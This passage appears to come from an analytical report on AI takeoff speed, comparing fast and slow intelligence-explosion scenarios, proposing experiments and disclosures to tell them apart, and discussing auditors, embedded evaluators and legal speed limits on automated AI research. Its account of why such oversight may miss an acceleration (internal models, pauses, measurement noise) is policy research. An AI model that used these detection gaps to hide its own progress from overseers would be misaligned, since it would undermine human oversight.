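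In the fast version, AI spends months improving its own software until it is vastly more capable than people, while physical technology hardly changes. Then, within months, weeks or even days, it develops technologies that would have taken people centuries. Someone who judged takeoff by new products and machines would see almost nothing until the very end.

In the slow version, AI still improves AI at an accelerating rate, but the loop also has to include the physical work of making chips and everything else that AI runs on. Progress in physical technology therefore visibly starts to speed up before 2028. It still takes only a few years to get from automated science to a world we wouldn't recognise. Cotra suspects that most people who worry less about AI expect neither version, and think automated science might make research modestly faster or only stop it from slowing down.

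Her two versions differ mostly in which feedback loop is strong enough. The fast one needs the software loop to sustain itself on existing chips, while the slow one can happen through the slower economic loop. Even if we knew that AI will be able to automate science in mid-2028, we wouldn't know which version will happen.

Cotra adds that her comparison is slightly artificial, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect automated science to come later. People also define "AGI" differently. Those who expect it within a year or two often mean a less capable system, so their takeoff from AGI to superintelligence looks longer than it would if they started counting from a more capable one.

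## What evidence would tell the two trajectories apart?

For the first year or so, a gradual takeoff and a sudden one can look almost identical. If the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes four months, three doublings take 12 months under steady growth and about 10.5 months under a self-sustaining acceleration with a total elasticity of 1.2. A doubling corresponds to about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the accelerating path is about 2.5 points ahead after a year. That gap is well within Epoch's 90% interval for a new record, which reaches about six points above its trend line.

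The gap takes about 16 months to grow to six points. By then progress is twice as fast as at the start, and in the model its speed doubles again about seven months later. Several strong AI models in a row would reveal the acceleration sooner than a single one, but clear proof from benchmark scores will still come late.

Epoch AI points out that more frequent releases can also be mistaken for faster progress. Suppose a company's best internal model gains 15 points a year, and the company releases its best model every six months. The best public model is then three months out of date on average, or almost four points behind. If the company starts releasing every two months, the average lag falls to one month, and the best public score gains an extra 2.5 points on average even though research is no faster. Epoch checked for this by drawing a sloping line between record-setting models instead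 of keeping the score flat until the next release, and its main conclusions stayed the same.

Industry totals can also mislead because their growth can speed up even when no single company's does. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it grew. If Anthropic kept growing tenfold a year after it came to earn most of the revenue, that would be a real acceleration for the industry.

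### Five observations that would help

Evidence about how AI research works can distinguish the trajectories earlier than capability scores can.

| What to observe | If takeoff is gradual | If takeoff is sudden |
|---|---|---|
| Research productivity gained from each extra ECI point | Stays too small to offset the growing difficulty of research | Becomes large enough to offset it, and keeps rising |
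| Progress while staff and computing power stay fixed | Slows down or stays steady | Speeds up |
| How AI contributes to research | Mostly by assisting people, whose share of the work shrinks over years | Autonomous work replaces assisted work within months |
| Where the gains appear | Mainly in tasks with quick, reliable checks | Also in choosing research directions and other work that is hard to check |
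| Cost of each further gain | Rises, even with better AI | Stays flat or falls |

All five concern the feedback loop. They would give little warning of a sudden jump caused by a new method, such as the brain-like learning Byrnes expects, because such a method might have no visible effect until somebody made it work.

Measuring the gain from each ECI point is difficult because people increasingly refuse to work without AI. In its latest trial with programmers, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of them were keeping some tasks out of the trial for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a trial of the benefit of extra capability instead, in which a company randomly gives some researchers its newest model and others an older one. Fewer people would object, and the result would be direct evidence on whether each ECI point adds the 15% that their estimate requires.

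Such a trial would have to be large, or compare models that are far apart. METR's first trial covered 246 tasks and was still far too imprecise to distinguish a 9% gain from a 15% gain. If the models were five points apart, gains of 9% and 15% per point would compound to 54% and about 100%, which are much easier to tell apart. The company would also have to count finished improvements to its models, since saving time on individual tasks doesn't speed up research by the same amount.

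Leading AI companies are unlikely to stop hiring and buying chips to test whether their progress continues. But a delayed data centre might provide a natural experiment if it left a company with roughly the same computing power for a year. Progress would probably continue for a while because researchers would still have promising ideas to try, so the test would be whether the company improved its methods faster in the second half of the year than in the first.

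The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of its autonomy, since people can still make every important decision in a laboratory where AI writes nearly all the code. A better measure would be the share of improvements that AI found, tested and selected without human involvement. Cunningham and colleagues also want to know how much progress a company gets per dollar from AI agents, people and mixed teams. If mixed teams keep doing best as models improve, co-improvement could last a long time. But if adding a person no longer improves the results, companies will have little reason apart from safety to keep people in the research.

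Cunningham and colleagues also recommend recording which parts of AI development benefit most from AI. If the gains stay where testing takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, the acceleration is more likely to be a growth spurt. If the gains spread to network design within a year or two, an important obstacle to a sudden takeoff is gone. But poor AI performance in ordinary office jobs isn't good evidence of a gradual takeoff, because an acceleration in AI research might not extend to those jobs.

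The cost of a further gain in capability depends on how much research it takes and how cheaply AI can do that research. Suppose each ECI point takes 15% more research effort than the last. If better AI makes a unit of effort 20% cheaper, the next point costs 8% less than the last. If it makes effort only 5% cheaper, the next point costs 9% more. This calculation has to hold chip prices constant, since cheaper hardware would also lower the cost.

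METR's NanoGPT experiment, in which agents stopped finding improvements once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, is a small-scale version of this test. Repeating it with every new model would show whether better agents keep finding improvements at higher levels of spending. In July 2026, METR published a survey of ways to measure how agents' performance changes with spending and how it compares with people's.

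### Testing whether researchers need more chips

The spending data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* supported opposite conclusions about whether more researchers can make up for too few chips. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly by randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they improve AI software.

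A company could test how much AI research depends on compute by randomly dividing similar researchers into two teams, giving one team a tenth as many chips as the other, and asking both to make training more efficient. If the restricted team did nearly as well, that would suggest that researchers can work around a shortage of chips, and a sudden takeoff on existing hardware would be more plausible. If it achieved very little, limited compute would probably hold back automated research too.

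Ho and Whitfill's figures give a rough idea of what "nearly as well" has to mean. If compute has a two-thirds weight in research, a team with a tenth of the chips makes about 22% as much progress, assuming that progress in a short experiment is proportional to research effort. Self-sustaining acceleration would require at least 34% if the return to research is 1.89, their estimate for language models, and at least 62% if it is 1.26, their estimate for computer vision.

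These percentages assume that the elasticity of substitution is one. Testing several budgets would show whether progress falls off more steeply as chips become scarcer, which would suggest that the true elasticity is lower. But a takeoff could give a laboratory thousands of times as much research labour per chip, far more than any experiment with human teams could test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead because it is cheaper. It would also let experimenters vary the amount of labour much more widely.

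Another difficulty, which Ho and Whitfill emphasise, is that only a few companies can afford the training run, at the scale of the leading models, needed to check whether the teams' improvements also work in large models. The restricted team might also do badly at first because its members were used to having plenty of chips, or do well because it borrowed ideas that other laboratories had discovered with more computing power.

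Ho and Whitfill propose two other kinds of experiment. One would test how reliably improvements carry over from small runs to large ones. If they usually do, researchers can learn a lot with few chips, which makes a sudden takeoff more likely. The other would vary training data and algorithms separately to see which has contributed more to progress. They think a large contribution from data would make a software explosion less likely, though this depends on whether AI can produce the data itself.

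Researchers have partly done both of these. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs at different sizes, and Patel and Han compared datasets and network designs from different years. But nobody seems to have published a randomised comparison of compute budgets. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were still asking AI companies for one, though they said it would be expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be useful but weak evidence, because programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed.

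One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that it would be better to study what prevents AI from doing real AI research tasks, such as its difficulty learning from few examples. That would help predict when full automation will arrive but not how fast progress would be afterwards, so both kinds of study seem worth doing.

### What companies could publish

Companies could answer some of these questions without running experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the biggest unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how companies divide their research spending, and how much AI contributes to technical advances.

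On efficiency, they mainly want to know how much computing power companies have used to train models since 2024. They also ask for efficiency estimates at several model sizes, which would help separate the effect of better ideas from that of more chips.

They ask companies to report separately what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI systems for research. They would also like staff numbers divided by seniority and between researchers and engineers. In their model, if a company spends sensibly, its spending shows how useful it finds each input. Suppose its use of AI researchers grows 100-fold in six months. Total research effort rises by about 5% if running them takes up an average of 1% of research spending over that time, and 2.5-fold if it takes up 20%.

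This share could become very important. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a day of research takes between 50,000 and 5 million tokens. If AI were as good as an expert researcher and cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if it used all that computing power for research.

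Collecting most of these figures seems feasible, because Anthropic already had many of them to show METR. According to Mowshowitz, it even had records that credited progress to particular employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains little of this because of Anthropic's redactions. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A less drastic option would be for Anthropic to publish overall figures, such as the share of its research spending that goes to running AI. These would help rivals much less than a description of its methods.

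### Reporting, auditors and speed limits

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* proposes making some of this reporting compulsory. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. They argue that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally for research or don't specify what companies must measure. They want the leading companies to give governments and independent auditors standard figures on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and what is holding progress back.

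They also suggest that outside evaluators test new systems before a company uses them internally, and that some evaluators work inside the companies permanently. They compare this to American nuclear regulation, which stations government inspectors at power plants. Evaluators who see the research every day would probably notice an acceleration long before it appeared in released models. But the evaluators would have to know what to look for, and according to a note in the paper itself, it is hard to define precisely when an intelligence explosion has begun.

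The paper also raises the possibility of limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period, but such a limit would be hard to enforce with today's measures. If a law allowed 15 ECI points a year and officials checked every three months, the allowed gain between checks would be less than four points, which is within the normal scatter. It would be easier to check how many chips are running automated research, and the paper suggests preparing ways for data centres to pause particular research workloads. It also warns that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favours.

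The authors don't claim that an explosion will happen, and they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. When they wrote, they thought AI had not yet raised research productivity enough to cause one, though newer systems were probably getting close. They also list obstacles that could prevent one, including the length of training runs, which can take three months or more.

Their most dramatic calculation assumes that Ho and Whitfill's estimates still hold after AI has automated all AI research. Each doubling of software quality would then take 76% as long as the last, and after about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as today. Such a strong loop would be easier to spot, since the first three doublings would take 10.6 months instead of 13.5, but governments would then have much less time to respond.

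The paper acknowledges weaknesses in this calculation. The true returns could be lower on a fixed number of chips, for the reasons Gundlach and colleagues give, or higher, because most estimates leave out improvements in later training and in the tools models use. The paper argues for preparing anyway, because an explosion could have very serious consequences and might leave no time to write new rules once it had started. This is a good reason to collect data now, which would do little harm if takeoff turned out to be gradual, but a weaker reason to put strict limits on progress, which would delay the benefits of AI even if no explosion was coming.

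### When a strong loop looks weak

Deliberate pauses like those of 2026 make all this evidence harder to interpret. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks was almost as long as the lead that a self-sustaining acceleration would build over its first three doublings in the example above. A company with a strong feedback loop could therefore pause once for safety reasons and appear to be on its old trend. Legal limits on the pace of progress would have the same effect. Anyone measuring the loop should therefore exclude pauses and measure how fast the company moved when it was working normally.

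If companies keep their best systems for their own research, the public record could look steady while progress inside the companies accelerates. Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer in its unreleased models than in its public ones.

Outsiders could still look for indirect signs. A company that suddenly raised the price of its models or limited their use might be moving chips to research, although it might also just have too many customers. Researchers can also count publicly reported discoveries, wherever they were made. In August 2026 METR published a note that used such counts in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to look for an acceleration. These counts can lag, since people may report a discovery long after AI made it, and they may miss a company's best new algorithms, which it has good reason to keep secret.
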